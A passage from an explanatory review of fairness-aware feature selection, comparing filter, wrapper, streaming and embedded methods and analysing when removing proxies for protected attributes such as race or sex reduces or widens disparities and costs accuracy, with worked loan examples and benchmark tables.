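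| Feature | Accuracy (× 10²) | Discrimination (× 10⁶) | Negative above α of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 3.61 | 5.05 | 7,200 |
| Length of stay | 1.83 | 2.31 | 7,900 |
| Age | 1.79 | 6.09 | 2,900 |
| Gender | 0.42 | 1.68 | 2,500 |
| Charge degree | 0.17 | 1.39 | 1,200 |

To check the scores, they retrained a classifier without each feature in turn. As the scores predicted, bias was lowest without age or without prior convictions, and dropping gender or charge degree barely changed the error. But a user who raises α and deletes features as their scores turn negative would first delete charge degree and gender, the two least discriminatory features, because they are nearly useless for prediction. α is also harder to interpret than a wrapper's weight, because it multiplies a product of three information quantities and has to be in the thousands to matter.

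The method also needs a lot of data. After grouping, the five features have 108 combinations of values. Including race and the label raises this to 432, with an average of about 12 records per combination. Fourteen features with three values each would have nearly 4.8 million combinations, about 100 for every row in Adult. Some newer filters, such as the one in *MINERVA* (2025), estimate mutual information with neural networks.

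### FairCFS

Ling, Xu and colleagues (2023) object that there are no clear criteria for choosing admissible features, and that a different choice can change a feature's classification from unfair to fair. Their algorithm, FairCFS, uses Markov blankets instead of a list of admissible features. The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these are known, no other variable adds information about the original variable.

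FairCFS finds the Markov blankets of the label and of the protected attribute, and considers only features in the label's blanket. It keeps a feature outside the protected attribute's blanket if the feature is independent of the protected attribute given that blanket. It keeps a feature in both blankets if the feature is independent of the protected attribute given some subset of the protected attribute's blanket.

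The first of these tests removes nothing if the blankets are correct, because every feature outside a variable's blanket is independent of that variable given the blanket. Suppose race affects postcode, postcode affects house value, and house value affects repayment. House value is in the label's blanket but not in race's, so FairCFS keeps it. But house value is independent of race only given postcode, which the model does not have, so it can act as a proxy for race.

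Ling and colleagues compared FairCFS with SeqSel and with the penalty-based wrapper of Belitz and colleagues. The table shows the accuracy of logistic regression, with the demographic parity difference in brackets.

| Dataset, protected attribute | Wrapper | SeqSel | FairCFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | 0.699 (0.116) | 0.698 (0.072) | 0.698 (0.012) |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.679 (0.242) | 0.630 (0.104) | 0.572 (0.035) |
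| Credit card default, gender | 0.797 (0.031) | 0.779 (0) | 0.779 (0) |
| Law school, race | 0.890 (0) | 0.890 (0.001) | 0.890 (0) |
| Oulad (students), gender | 0.687 (0.019) | 0.681 (0.009) | 0.680 (0) |
| School mathematics, gender | 0.813 (0.182) | 0.821 (0.095) | 0.919 (0.136) |
| School Portuguese, gender | 0.869 (0.091) | 0.875 (0.094) | 0.928 (0.057) |

FairCFS has or ties for the smallest gap on six of the seven datasets. Ling and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable, but on COMPAS it is 11 points less accurate than the wrapper.

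Several of the zero gaps probably come from models that predict the same label for everyone. On the credit card data, SeqSel and FairCFS both have no gap and an accuracy of 0.7788, which is exactly the share of people in that dataset who did not default. On German Credit, approving everyone would give an accuracy of 0.70, and FairCFS reaches 0.698 with almost no gap. Once a filter has removed most of the useful features, a logistic regression may just predict the more common label. The geometric mean used in LGAFFS would reveal this problem, but plain accuracy does not.

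The higher accuracy on the two school datasets has little to do with fairness. Six causal selection methods that ignore the protected attribute reached an accuracy of 0.91 to 0.92 on the mathematics dataset, and five of them had a slightly smaller gap than FairCFS.

The credit card data also show that selecting features without running the classifier can lead to poor accuracy. With k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases, accuracy was 0.37 for FairCFS and 0.44 for SeqSel, compared with 0.79 for the wrapper. FairCFS and SeqSel were both below 0.5, so reversing their predictions would have made them more accurate.

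### Features that arrive one at a time

Streaming selection applies when the rows are fixed but new columns keep arriving, as when a bank adds new measures of customer behaviour to detect fraud. A wrapper would have to repeat its search each time a column arrived.

*Fair Streaming Feature Selection* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea of FairCFS to this setting. Its algorithm, FairSFS, tests whether each new feature depends on the protected attribute, given the related features found so far. If it does, the algorithm sets the feature aside. Otherwise it keeps the feature if it helps predict the label. It also rechecks the features it has set aside and releases any that are unconditionally independent of the protected attribute.

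The features FairSFS selects can depend on the order in which they arrive. In the house-value example, if postcode arrives first, FairSFS sets it aside, finds that house value is independent of race given postcode, and keeps house value. If house value arrives first, FairSFS sets it aside permanently. With logistic regression, the results on the seven datasets resemble those of FairCFS, including the accuracy of 0.7788 and the gap of zero on the credit card data.

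SFCF, the algorithm in *Fairness-Aware Streaming Feature Selection with Causal Graphs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), rejects every feature that is related to the protected attribute, directly or through other features. To make up for the lost accuracy, it then rechecks features it had dropped only because they duplicated a rejected one. One version, SFCF-AD1, restores such a feature if it is unrelated to the protected attribute.

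Averaged over five datasets, the equalized-odds gap was 0.223 with all features, 0.151 without the protected attribute and 0.104 with SFCF-AD1. Accuracy was 0.792, 0.785 and 0.748, respectively. The accuracy loss was much larger in one case, where the algorithm kept only one of 12 features and accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.55.

On a dataset with 123 features, the three versions of SFCF took between 1.3 and 3.5 seconds. FairExp, an older method that also constructs new features, took 658,818 seconds, or more than seven days.

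### Embedded selection

An embedded method can include fairness by adding a second penalty to the one that removes features. In a logistic regression, training would then minimise

prediction loss + λ₁ × size of the coefficients + λ₂ × dependence between predictions and group.

The first penalty is the lasso penalty, and the second discourages predictions that differ between groups. A single training run replaces the search over subsets, although the bank still has to try several values of λ₁ and λ₂. Unlike a filter, the method accounts for how the model uses each feature. But the selection is specific to that model, and the fairness penalty does not necessarily remove proxies. It can even lead the model to keep one proxy to offset the effect of another.

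Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, combine fairness with feature selection for data that may have more features than records, without requiring the protected attribute. They first estimate each person's group from a few related features, using a mixture model, which treats the population as a blend of groups with different typical values. They then subtract the part of every feature that the estimated group predicts, and fit a logistic regression that penalises correlation between its predicted probabilities and the group. A Bayesian method called SEMMS selects the features by giving each coefficient some probability of being exactly zero.

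Their simulations show how selection can bring in a proxy. They generated 100 records with 104 features, four of which determined the outcome. Group membership shifted the average of one of these four and the average of a feature with no effect on the outcome. When the shift in the irrelevant feature was very large, SEMMS selected it in about half of the runs, and the error rose. The feature looked predictive because it and the outcome were both related to group membership.

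The evidence from real data is more limited. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 452 patients and 279 attributes, SEMMS selected six features before the fairness step began, so fairness had no influence on the choice. On Adult, which has so few features that selection was unnecessary, the method reduced the equalized-odds gap from 0.046 to 0.025 and accuracy from 0.856 to 0.837. The estimates of group membership were also rough, with an AUC of 0.70 for sex on Adult and 0.57 on the heart data.

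*A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) selects features that still help predict the outcome once the protected attribute is known. On data about school students, conditioning on sex raised the number of excluded features from four to 11 out of 30, and performance fell slightly. The experiment did not measure disparity. The criterion resembles the Federal Reserve's definition of a proxy, so it could keep a feature like "husband".

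### When filters and wrappers agree

If the selected features are jointly independent of the group, so is anything a classifier computes from them, and approval rates will be equal across groups for any classifier and threshold. A wrapper would measure a gap close to zero for the same features, but only for the classifier it used. Filters and wrappers should therefore give the same fairness result when there is enough data to establish joint independence. The subsets they select can still differ in accuracy, because the wrapper may find a more accurate one whose disparity is acceptable.

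Filters and wrappers disagree when the information in the features differs from what the classifier does with it. A linear model cannot use two features that reveal the group only through their interaction, so a wrapper built on that model would give no fairness reason to remove them, while a filter that tests them jointly would. Disparities can also cancel out. If one group has lower incomes but longer repayment histories, a filter may reject both features, while a wrapper may find that the model using both has almost no gap.

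Conversely, a filter can miss a problem that a wrapper finds when many weak associations add up. Suppose the bank has 1,000 records, half from each group, and 25 features that are independent of one another within each group. Each feature averages 0.1 standard deviations higher in group a. A test with a threshold of 0.01 misses a difference that small about 84% of the time, so SeqSel would admit around 21 of the 25. GrpSel's first joint test would almost certainly detect the dependence, but the algorithm would then keep splitting the features into smaller sets, and most of the features would pass in those sets.

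If all 25 features are equally useful for predicting repayment, a good model adds them up. The total differs between the groups by 0.1 × √25 = 0.5 standard deviations. Approving everyone above the midpoint between the two group averages means approving 60% of group a and 40% of group b. A wrapper would almost certainly detect this gap of 0.20, since the standard error of its measurement would be about 0.03.

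Hybrid methods use a filter to make a shortlist and a wrapper to refine it. *A Copula Based Supervised Filter for Feature Selection in Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2025) lists them as a separate family. In this example, the bank would pass the 21 admitted features to backward elimination, which scores at most 231 subsets. The first subset contains all 21 features, so the bank would measure the gap for the whole shortlist before removing anything.

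## Does removing proxies reduce discrimination?

A bank that finds proxies for race in its records will usually want to delete them, hoping that its decisions will then differ less between groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use the term anti-classification for the principle that decisions should not explicitly use protected attributes or their proxies. Ur Rehman and colleagues have a similar aim for their genetic search, which they use to "lose information associated with human prejudice and bias encoded in feature space".

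The argument for removal has four premises:

1. The disparity enters the model through particular features, which the bank can identify.
2. Deleting those features deletes the information about the group.
3. The retrained model will not rebuild that information from the remaining features.
4. A model with less information about the group has a smaller disparity.

Each of these is true in some cases and false in others.

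### Features, labels and missing records

A disparity can come from the labels or the sample as well as from the features. Past loan officers may have recorded one group's outcomes too harshly, or the bank may have few records of that group. Ceccon and colleagues tested both possibilities by deliberately damaging training data and measuring the result on undamaged test data. In one experiment they deleted some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training set. In another they changed some or all of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable.

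The table shows the gap in true positive rates between groups. Proxy strength is the AUC of a classifier that predicts the group from the other features.

| Dataset, protected attribute | Proxy strength | Original data | Group deleted | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
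| Communities and Crime, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German Credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Deleting the whole disadvantaged group raised the gap significantly in only two of the eight cases, and lowered it significantly in one. Changing a fifth of the favourable labels raised it significantly in four. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers worry too much about underrepresentation in training data and too little about label bias, though they warn against using this as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They would rather use scarce records of disadvantaged groups to test models than to train them.

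The features stayed the same throughout these experiments, so they were not the source of the extra disparity. But a model can learn from biased labels to treat women more harshly only if its inputs distinguish women from men, at least roughly. Consistent with this, even changing every favourable label in the disadvantaged group made no significant difference on COMPAS and Folktables, which have the weakest proxies. The eight cases differ in many other ways, so the pattern across them is weak evidence. In a better test, Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most correlated with the group from Adult and Folktables, one at a time. As the proxies got weaker, the changed labels did less damage to fairness.

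When proxies are weaker, biased labels for one group can harm both groups. On Folktables, changing one group's labels lowered the true positive rate in both, because the model could not separate the people with changed labels from similar people in the other group. The gap between the two rates stayed small partly because the advantaged group's rate fell too.

### Redundant encoding

Deleting the strongest proxies can leave much of the group information in place, because several features often carry the same information. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues measured it on the Adult dataset in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness Under Unawareness Setting* (2023). Without gender and marital status, a classifier could still predict gender with an AUC of 0.94. They then removed age, race and every feature correlated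 above 0.35 with any of these four attributes. Only six features remained: education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. A classifier using these six could still predict gender with an AUC of about 0.80 and was right about 75% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing "male".

When the bank deletes one proxy and retrains, the model also gives more weight to the others. Suppose past outcomes differ on average between two equally large groups, and the bank has k proxies and no other useful features. Each proxy equals group membership plus independent random noise of the same variance as membership itself. A linear regression then reproduces

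k / (k + 1)

of the difference between the group averages. With two proxies this is two thirds. If the bank deletes one, the model still reproduces half of the difference, because the weight on the other proxy rises from 1/3 to 1/2. With ten proxies, deleting one lowers the figure only from 91% to 90%.

Cornacchia and colleagues also trained seven ordinary classifiers on Adult before and after the deletions. Accuracy fell for all seven. The gap in true positive rates narrowed for four and widened for three, and its average fell from 0.053 to 0.047. The test set contains only about 165 high-income women, so their true positive rate has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than nearly all of these changes. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether removal helped or harmed any particular model.

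They also devised a measure that does not depend on the labels. For each person the model refuses, software generates 100 altered profiles that the model would accept, and a second classifier predicts the sex of each. Before the deletions, about 80% of the altered profiles of refused women were classified as male, while only about 10% of those of refused men were classified as female. After the deletions, this gap shrank from 74 points to 18 for a support vector machine but grew from 71 to 92 for a neural network, so the neural network's decisions still depended on features related to sex. This doesn't prove discrimination, because weekly hours and education were among the features most closely tied to the change in predicted sex, and both also affect income.

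Removing a proxy still works when one feature carries most of the information about the protected attribute. When Ceccon and colleagues deleted the feature most correlated with the protected attribute, the disparity barely changed on Folktables but fell sharply on Adult with marital status as the protected attribute, because Adult's relationship field nearly duplicates marital status. Where several features encode the group, Ceccon and colleagues could keep deleting features until a classifier predicted the group no better than chance, but a bank may then have little left to predict repayment with.

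Removing only the protected attribute sometimes helps too. *Assessing Fairness in Classification Parity of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare* (2021) compared models of hospital length of stay with and without age, gender and race. Removing the attribute usually reduced the variance in performance between groups, often by 10% to 30%, though the reduction was not statistically significant for gender. Including the attribute improved performance by less than 5% in most cases.

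### Omitted-variable bias

Leaving out the protected attribute can also make a model rely more on proxies. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Suppose the recorded outcome y depends on a feature x and on group membership a, which is 0 or 1:

y = βx + γa + noise.

If the bank leaves out group membership a, a linear regression gives x the weight β + γδ, where δ is the slope from regressing a on x. The extra term γδ is the part of the group effect that the regression attributes to x. It is zero only if membership has no effect of its own or is uncorrelated with x.

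*Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2019) illustrates the problem with eight imaginary college applicants. A is the protected group, and the SAT is an American admissions test.

| Applicant | Group | SAT | Activities | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1600 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | A | 1500 | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | A | 1500 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | A | 1400 | 6 | No |
| 5 | B | 1400 | 6 | Yes |
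| 6 | B | 1300 | 5 | Yes |
| 7 | B | 1200 | 4 | No |
| 8 | B | 1200 | 4 | No |

Applicants 4 and 5 differ only in their group, and the college admits only applicant 5. Group A still has the higher admission rate (75% versus 50%) because its members have better test scores.

A linear regression on all the columns gives 100 SAT points a weight of 0.52 and membership of group A a penalty of 0.93. Without the group column, the weight on 100 SAT points falls to 0.24. High scores are more common in group A, so the regression shifts part of the penalty onto SAT scores: 0.52 − 0.93 × 0.30 = 0.24. The weight on each activity rises from 0.016 to 0.025, so the number of activities equivalent to 100 SAT points falls from 33 to fewer than 10. The model no longer uses group membership directly, but it now undervalues SAT scores, the strength that most distinguishes group A.

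### Train-then-mask

Ghili and colleagues' remedy is to keep the protected attribute during training and neutralise it afterwards. They call this train-then-mask:

1. Train the most accurate classifier, h*, on all the features, including the protected attribute.
2. When making predictions, give everyone the same value of the protected attribute, for example 0.
3. Add a constant τ to every score, choosing the τ that gives the highest accuracy on validation data, and approve everyone whose adjusted score is above 1/2.

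In the college example, training with the group column keeps the SAT weight at 0.52, and masking cancels the penalty of 0.93. Applicants 4 and 5 now have the same score. The most accurate cutoff admits applicants 1 to 6, who are all of group A and half of group B, so the difference in admission rates doubles from 25 to 50 percentage points. Ghili and colleagues consider this right, since group A did better despite the discrimination, but a college that wanted demographic parity would not. The example is too small to show what masking adds, because the regression without the group column ranks the eight applicants in the same order and would admit the same six with its best cutoff.

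The method satisfies a definition called EL-fairness, for "explicit and latent". A classifier has no explicit discrimination if people who differ only in the protected attribute get the same prediction. It has no latent discrimination if it never reverses the order in which h* ranks two members of the same group. Formally, for any two such people x and x′,

h*(x) > h*(x′) implies h(x) ≥ h(x′),

and people with equal scores under h* must also have equal scores under h. The reasoning is that h* has the protected attribute itself and so does not need a proxy for it. If another classifier ranks members of one group differently, a proxy may be the cause.

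The guarantee requires h* to be separable, which means that one can write it as

h*(x) = g(a, K(x₁, …, xₙ)),

where K combines all the other features into one number, and g always rises or always falls as K increases. K then determines the ranking within each group, so setting everyone's a to 0 cannot reverse it. Under this condition, train-then-mask is EL-fair for every τ, and the τ with the highest accuracy gives the most accurate EL-fair classifier. Logistic regression and linear support vector machines are separable. A neural network generally isn't, because a feature may raise its predictions for one group and lower them for the other.

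The table shows accuracy, with the demographic parity difference in brackets. The protected attributes are sex for Adult, age for German Credit and race for COMPAS.

| Dataset, model | All features | Attribute omitted | Train-then-mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, SVM | 0.825 (0.170) | 0.824 (0.163) | 0.823 (0.092) |
| German Credit, SVM | 0.75 (0.26) | 0.73 (0.23) | 0.74 (0.19) |
| COMPAS, SVM | 0.768 (0.35) | 0.765 (0.22) | 0.766 (0.20) |
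| Adult, neural network | 0.825 (0.173) | 0.824 (0.167) | 0.823 (0.101) |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.72 (0.23) | 0.69 (0.17) | 0.73 (0.16) |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.767 (0.35) | 0.741 (0.25) | 0.740 (0.22) |

The Adult dataset gives the clearest evidence of omitted-variable bias. Omitting sex hardly changed the gap, but masking it after training reduced the gap by about 40%, with almost no further loss of accuracy. On the other two datasets, masking was only 0.01 to 0.04 better than omission, and chance could easily explain the difference on German Credit, which has just 1,000 people. With neural networks, masking still reversed the order of 6% to 26% of pairs within groups, slightly fewer than omission did.

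Train-then-mask does not aim for equal approval rates. It leaves in place any difference that comes from the other features, which is why a gap of 0.09 remains on Adult. An older method that relabels borderline training cases reduced the gap to 0.053, but accuracy fell to 0.807. Train-then-mask also assumes the ranking within each group is fair, so it would preserve, for example, a past bias against women from one district.

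### When removal widens the gap

A model can produce a larger disparity between groups when it has less information about who belongs to which group. Suppose that ability to repay is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in each of two equally large groups, and that everyone at 60 or above would repay. A bank sees only a test score and a postcode. The score equals ability in group A but understates it by 10 points in group B, and the postcode reveals the group.

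With both features, a model can learn to approve people from A who score at least 60 and people from B who score at least 50. It approves 40% of each group and makes no errors. Without the postcode, it has to use one cutoff for everyone:

| Cutoff | Approved in A | Approved in B | Unqualified but approved | Qualified but refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 40% | 10% of A | None |
| 55 | 45% | 35% | 5% of A | 5% of B |
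| 60 | 40% | 30% | None | 10% of B |

Any cutoff from 50 to 60 gives the lowest overall error rate, 5%, and a 10-point gap in approval rates. Deleting a perfect proxy for the group has made the decisions less accurate and less equal. Train-then-mask doesn't help, because it also ends with one cutoff for everyone. It can correct a penalty against a group in the labels, but in this example the error is in the test rather than the labels.

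In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue more generally that blinding an algorithm to race is misguided and may do harm. They think a preference for fairness should change how an organisation uses its predictions, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups, but should not change the prediction model itself. Using college admissions data, they found that including race could increase both equity and efficiency. The loan example shows why. However many people from group B the bank decides to approve, it will choose them better if it knows how to read their test scores.

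This argument assumes that the bank may treat group membership as an input, and that its labels measure what it cares about. It also concerns a decision-maker who wants a fair result. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, show that the effect of deleting a feature depends on the aims of whoever uses the data:

- A malicious user looks for the most discriminatory rule that the features allow. Deleting a feature can never make that rule worse, and may make it less harmful.
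- A user who wants both fairness and accuracy can never lose from having an extra feature, because it is always possible to ignore it.
- A user who simply minimises errors may become more or less fair.

Removing proxies therefore makes sense as a protection against malicious users. Most banks are closer to users who train a model for accuracy and accept whatever disparity results. For such users, Lechner and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of features, deleting a feature can increase or reduce unfairness depending on which other features the model uses. They measure unfairness by equalized odds, and the result holds even for some features that have no correlation with the group or the label.

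Approval rates can behave the same way. Suppose the population is the same, but the bank uses a training certificate instead of the test. In group A, exactly the qualified 40% hold the certificate, while in group B a random 40% do. Across both groups, 70% of certificate holders are qualified, so a model without the postcode approves them all, and the approval rate is 40% in each group. A model with the postcode refuses everyone in group B, because the certificate doesn't predict qualification there and nobody has more than a 40% chance of being qualified. Deleting the postcode therefore closes a gap of 40 points and raises the error rate from 20% to 24%. When the bank used the test, deleting the postcode opened a gap of 10 points.

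How much the remaining features reveal about the group is a reliable guide to disparity only when those features are jointly independent of the group, and features that are independent in one population of applicants may not be in another. Lechner and colleagues also prove that any rule that approves some people and refuses others has a gap between groups above 0.9 in some possible population.

### When removal helps

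When the labels are biased, removing a proxy can reduce discrimination, unlike in the earlier example of the test. Suppose the test is now accurate for everyone, but the bank trains its model on the decisions of past loan officers, who rated people from group A as good risks if they scored at least 60 but required at least 70 from group B. With the postcode, the model reproduces these decisions perfectly and approves 40% of group A and 30% of group B. Without it, the model has to use a single cutoff between 60 and 70 for everyone, so it approves the same share of each group.

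| | Postcode kept | Postcode deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Biased test, correct labels: approval gap | 0 | 10 points |
| Biased test, correct labels: errors | 0% | 5% |
| Correct test, biased labels: approval gap | 10 points | 0 |
| Correct test, biased labels: errors against the recorded labels | 0% | 5% |
| Correct test, biased labels: errors against true ability | 5% | 0% to 10% |

The true error rate in the last row depends on which group is larger, because that determines the model's cutoff. If group A is larger, most people who score between 60 and 70 have the favourable label, so the model sets its cutoff at 60 and makes no true errors. If group B is larger, the model sets its cutoff at 70 and rejects qualified people who score between 60 and 70 in both groups. In that case, deleting the postcode makes treatment equal by applying group B's unfair cutoff to group A as well, much as on Folktables.

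Measuring the lost accuracy against the recorded labels is misleading. By that measure, the bank loses five points of accuracy when it deletes the postcode, even if its decisions have improved. In a hiring example from Gradient Institute's *Ignorance isn’t bliss*, retraining a model without gender, on experience alone, lowered its accuracy from 77% to 74%. If past hiring was biased against women, which the example leaves open, some of that accuracy may have been lost only because the model stopped repeating the bias.

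### Adding features instead

If a missing feature can cause a disparity, collecting more features might reduce it. Zhang and Harman (2021), in *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, found that larger feature sets improved fairness by 38% on average and also raised accuracy. Larger training sets did not improve fairness, and could reduce it when the features were insufficient. The feature-set result is evidence against the idea that fairness generally improves as a model gets less information, although an average over many feature sets doesn't show that any particular proxy is worth keeping.

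Elzayn and Goldin provide a partial explanation. They trained models on one feature, then on progressively more, always leaving out the protected attribute and recalibrating each model. Total unfairness fell fairly steadily as they added features, which is what their accounting identity implies for more accurate models. But its two components, miscalibration and score imbalance, changed in relative size and sometimes in sign, so an extra feature can still make one kind of unfairness worse. The identity also does not cover the approval gap, and in the certificate example the postcode made the model more accurate but that gap much wider.

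More recent evidence is less favourable to adding features. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) gave a language model summaries of case notes and the most important feature in a table, then added up to ten more features in order of importance. The extra features did not reliably improve fairness, and the first feature alone did about as well or slightly better. In prompts without the summaries, that first feature raised accuracy but could worsen fairness, which the paper attributes to the feature's correlation with historically unequal access.

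The studies do not contradict one another if the disparities they measured have different causes. Including a feature can reduce a disparity if it corrects an error in other features, as the postcode does in the test example, or increase the disparity if it helps the model reproduce biased labels. The bank may not know whether its postcode feature does one, the other, or both.

### Measuring the effect of removal

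A wrapper retrains the model without the postcode and measures the resulting gap between groups, so the bank does not have to guess it. If other proxies replace the postcode, or if the model needed the postcode to interpret the test, the measurement will include that effect.

With the biased test, using both features gives perfect accuracy and no approval gap, so the wrapper keeps the postcode whatever the penalty weight w on that gap. With biased labels, keeping the postcode gives a score of 1 − 0.10w and deleting it gives 0.95, so the wrapper deletes it if w is above 0.5.

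But the wrapper depends on the labels, and with a different measure of fairness it would make the wrong choice in the second case. Measured against the loan officers' verdicts, the model with the postcode makes no errors, so it satisfies equalized odds. Removing the postcode lowers the recorded accuracy and creates an equalized odds gap. With a cutoff of 60, for example, the recorded false positive rate is 0% in group A and 14% in group B. A wrapper that penalises this gap would always keep the postcode, even though the resulting model refuses a quarter of the qualified people in group B.

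Ceccon and colleagues warn that label bias is likely to go unnoticed when the training and test data share it, and recommend that developers look for several different outcome labels. A bank whose only labels are past officers' decisions could score feature subsets on the approval gap, which does not depend on the labels. If the bank also has repayment records for approved applicants, it can check those approvals against actual repayment, but it will not know how many refused applicants would have repaid.

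## The accuracy cost of removing a proxy, and ways to keep part of its signal

Deleting the postcode may make the bank's predictions less accurate, whatever it does to the gap between groups. The size of this loss depends on how much information about repayment the postcode adds to the other features, so even a feature that reveals race almost perfectly can sometimes be removed without any loss of accuracy.

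### The cost in information

Suppose the bank has an ideal predictor, which outputs the true probability of repayment for each combination of inputs. Log loss measures how good such probabilities are. For each borrower, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. An output of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the borrower repays and 1.61 if they default.

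The average log loss of an ideal predictor equals the uncertainty about the label that remains once the inputs are known, written H(Y | inputs). Let P be the proxy and R the rest of the features. Deleting P then raises the loss by

H(Y | R) − H(Y | R, P) = I(Y; P | R),

which is the information P carries about the label beyond the other features. This is never negative, so an ideal predictor cannot gain from losing a feature. The loss in accuracy is a different quantity, as three simple cases show:

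| Effect of the postcode on the predicted probability | Rise in log loss if deleted | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| None, because other features duplicate it | 0 | 0 |
| Changes 0.8 to 0.7 or 0.9, equally often | 0.032 | 0 |
| Changes 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6, equally often | 0.020 | 10 points |

In the second case, the bank approves everyone with or without the postcode, so its decisions stay the same. In the third, the postcode determines who gets a loan. Accuracy cannot fall by more than √(I/2), where I is the rise in log loss, and the drop in the third case is close to this limit.

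As with disparity, the effects of removing several features on accuracy do not add up. If two features are identical, removing one leaves accuracy unchanged, but removing both loses whatever accuracy their shared signal contributed.

Khodadadian and colleagues' accuracy score is similar but assumes that the protected attribute is also known. This matters when a feature predicts repayment only through group membership. Suppose the third case arises because the postcode reveals race and the two groups have base rates of 60% and 40%. Once race is known, the postcode adds nothing, so its score is zero. But a bank that leaves race out of its model loses ten percentage points of accuracy when it deletes the postcode.

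### When removal raises accuracy

Real models have to estimate the effect of each feature from limited data, and a poor estimate can be worse than none. In a linear regression trained on n records, keeping one more feature adds about σ²/n to the expected squared error on new cases, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome. Deleting the feature adds β²v, where β is its true weight and v is the part of its variance that the other features do not explain. Deletion therefore improves predictions if

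β²v < σ²/n.

Redundant proxies have a small v, so they are most likely to meet this condition. If σ = 1, β = 0.1 and the proxy has variance 1, of which the other features explain 90%, then v = 0.1 and the two sides are equal at 1,000 records, the size of German Credit. With the 48,842 records in Adult, the bank should keep the feature if it cares only about accuracy.

This is one reason Kohavi and John's wrapper could make decision trees more accurate by discarding features. Improving accuracy is usually harder when features are selected for fairness, and LGAFFS lost accuracy on seven of the nine problems outside the school data.

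### The cost of parity itself

The bank may also lose accuracy because it wants equal approval rates, whichever features it uses. Zhao and Gordon proved a lower limit on this loss, in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019). In any group, the approval rate can differ from the base rate only if the classifier makes mistakes, so the error rate is at least as large as that difference. Suppose the base rates are p and p − d, and both groups have the same approval rate q. Then

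error in group a + error in group b ≥ |p − q| + |p − d − q| ≥ d.

If the groups are equally large, the overall error rate is at least d/2. With base rates of 60% and 40%, as in the first loan example, d is 0.20 and a perfect classifier loses at least ten points of accuracy. Any common approval rate between 40% and 60% gives exactly this loss. If the bank tolerates a gap of δ between the groups' approval rates, the minimum loss is (d − δ)/2, so allowing a gap of 0.10 halves it.

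When the groups differ in size, changing only the smaller group's decisions loses the least accuracy. The minimum loss is then d times the smaller group's share. The next table applies this to the benchmark datasets, using the base rates and group sizes that Ceccon and colleagues report.

| Dataset, protected attribute | Difference in base rates | Share of smaller group | Minimum loss for a perfect classifier |
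|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.20 | 32% | 6.4 points |
| COMPAS, race | 0.13 | 40% | 5.3 points |
| German Credit, age | 0.15 | 19% | 2.8 points |
| Folktables employment, race | 0.06 | 11% | 0.7 points |

A small overall loss of accuracy can come with a large loss for the minority. On Adult, the most accurate classifier that satisfies demographic parity wrongly predicts a high income for 20% of women and makes no mistakes about men. Under any classifier that satisfies demographic parity, at least one group has an error rate of d/2 or more, where d is the difference between the groups' base rates. Equal opportunity has no such minimum, because a perfect classifier satisfies it.

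Imperfect classifiers usually lose less, since many of their decisions are close calls. If an applicant has a 52% chance of repaying, refusing them lowers expected accuracy by only 0.04 of a decision. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use this to estimate the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve at each level of disparity. For demographic parity with two equally large groups, the best rule approves people whose probability of repaying is at least

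1/2 + λ in the group with more approvals, and 1/2 − λ in the other,

where λ is just large enough to bring the gap down to the permitted level.

Suppose the probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group a and from 0 to 0.8 in group b. The base rates are again 60% and 40%. With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the bank approves 62.5% of group a and 37.5% of group b, and its accuracy is 71.25%. With thresholds of 0.6 for group a and 0.4 for group b, it approves 50% of each group, and its accuracy is 70%. Equalizing the approval rates therefore lowers accuracy by 1.25 percentage points, compared with 10 points for a perfect classifier.

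The estimate needs only each person's probability and group. On Adult, with probabilities from a logistic regression, none of the fair classifiers that Sharma, Koç and colleagues tested did better than the estimated limit. A bank could use the same calculation to see how much of a wrapper's lost accuracy comes from the parity target and how much from the features it deleted. But the limit assumes the bank can use each person's group in its decisions, so a wrapper that excludes group may be unable to reach it.

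The accuracy lost by removing a proxy is separate from the accuracy lost by reaching parity, so the bank can remove a proxy, lose accuracy and still not reach parity. In the earlier example of the biased test, deleting the postcode raised the error rate by five points and created a ten-point approval gap.

### Accuracy on biased labels

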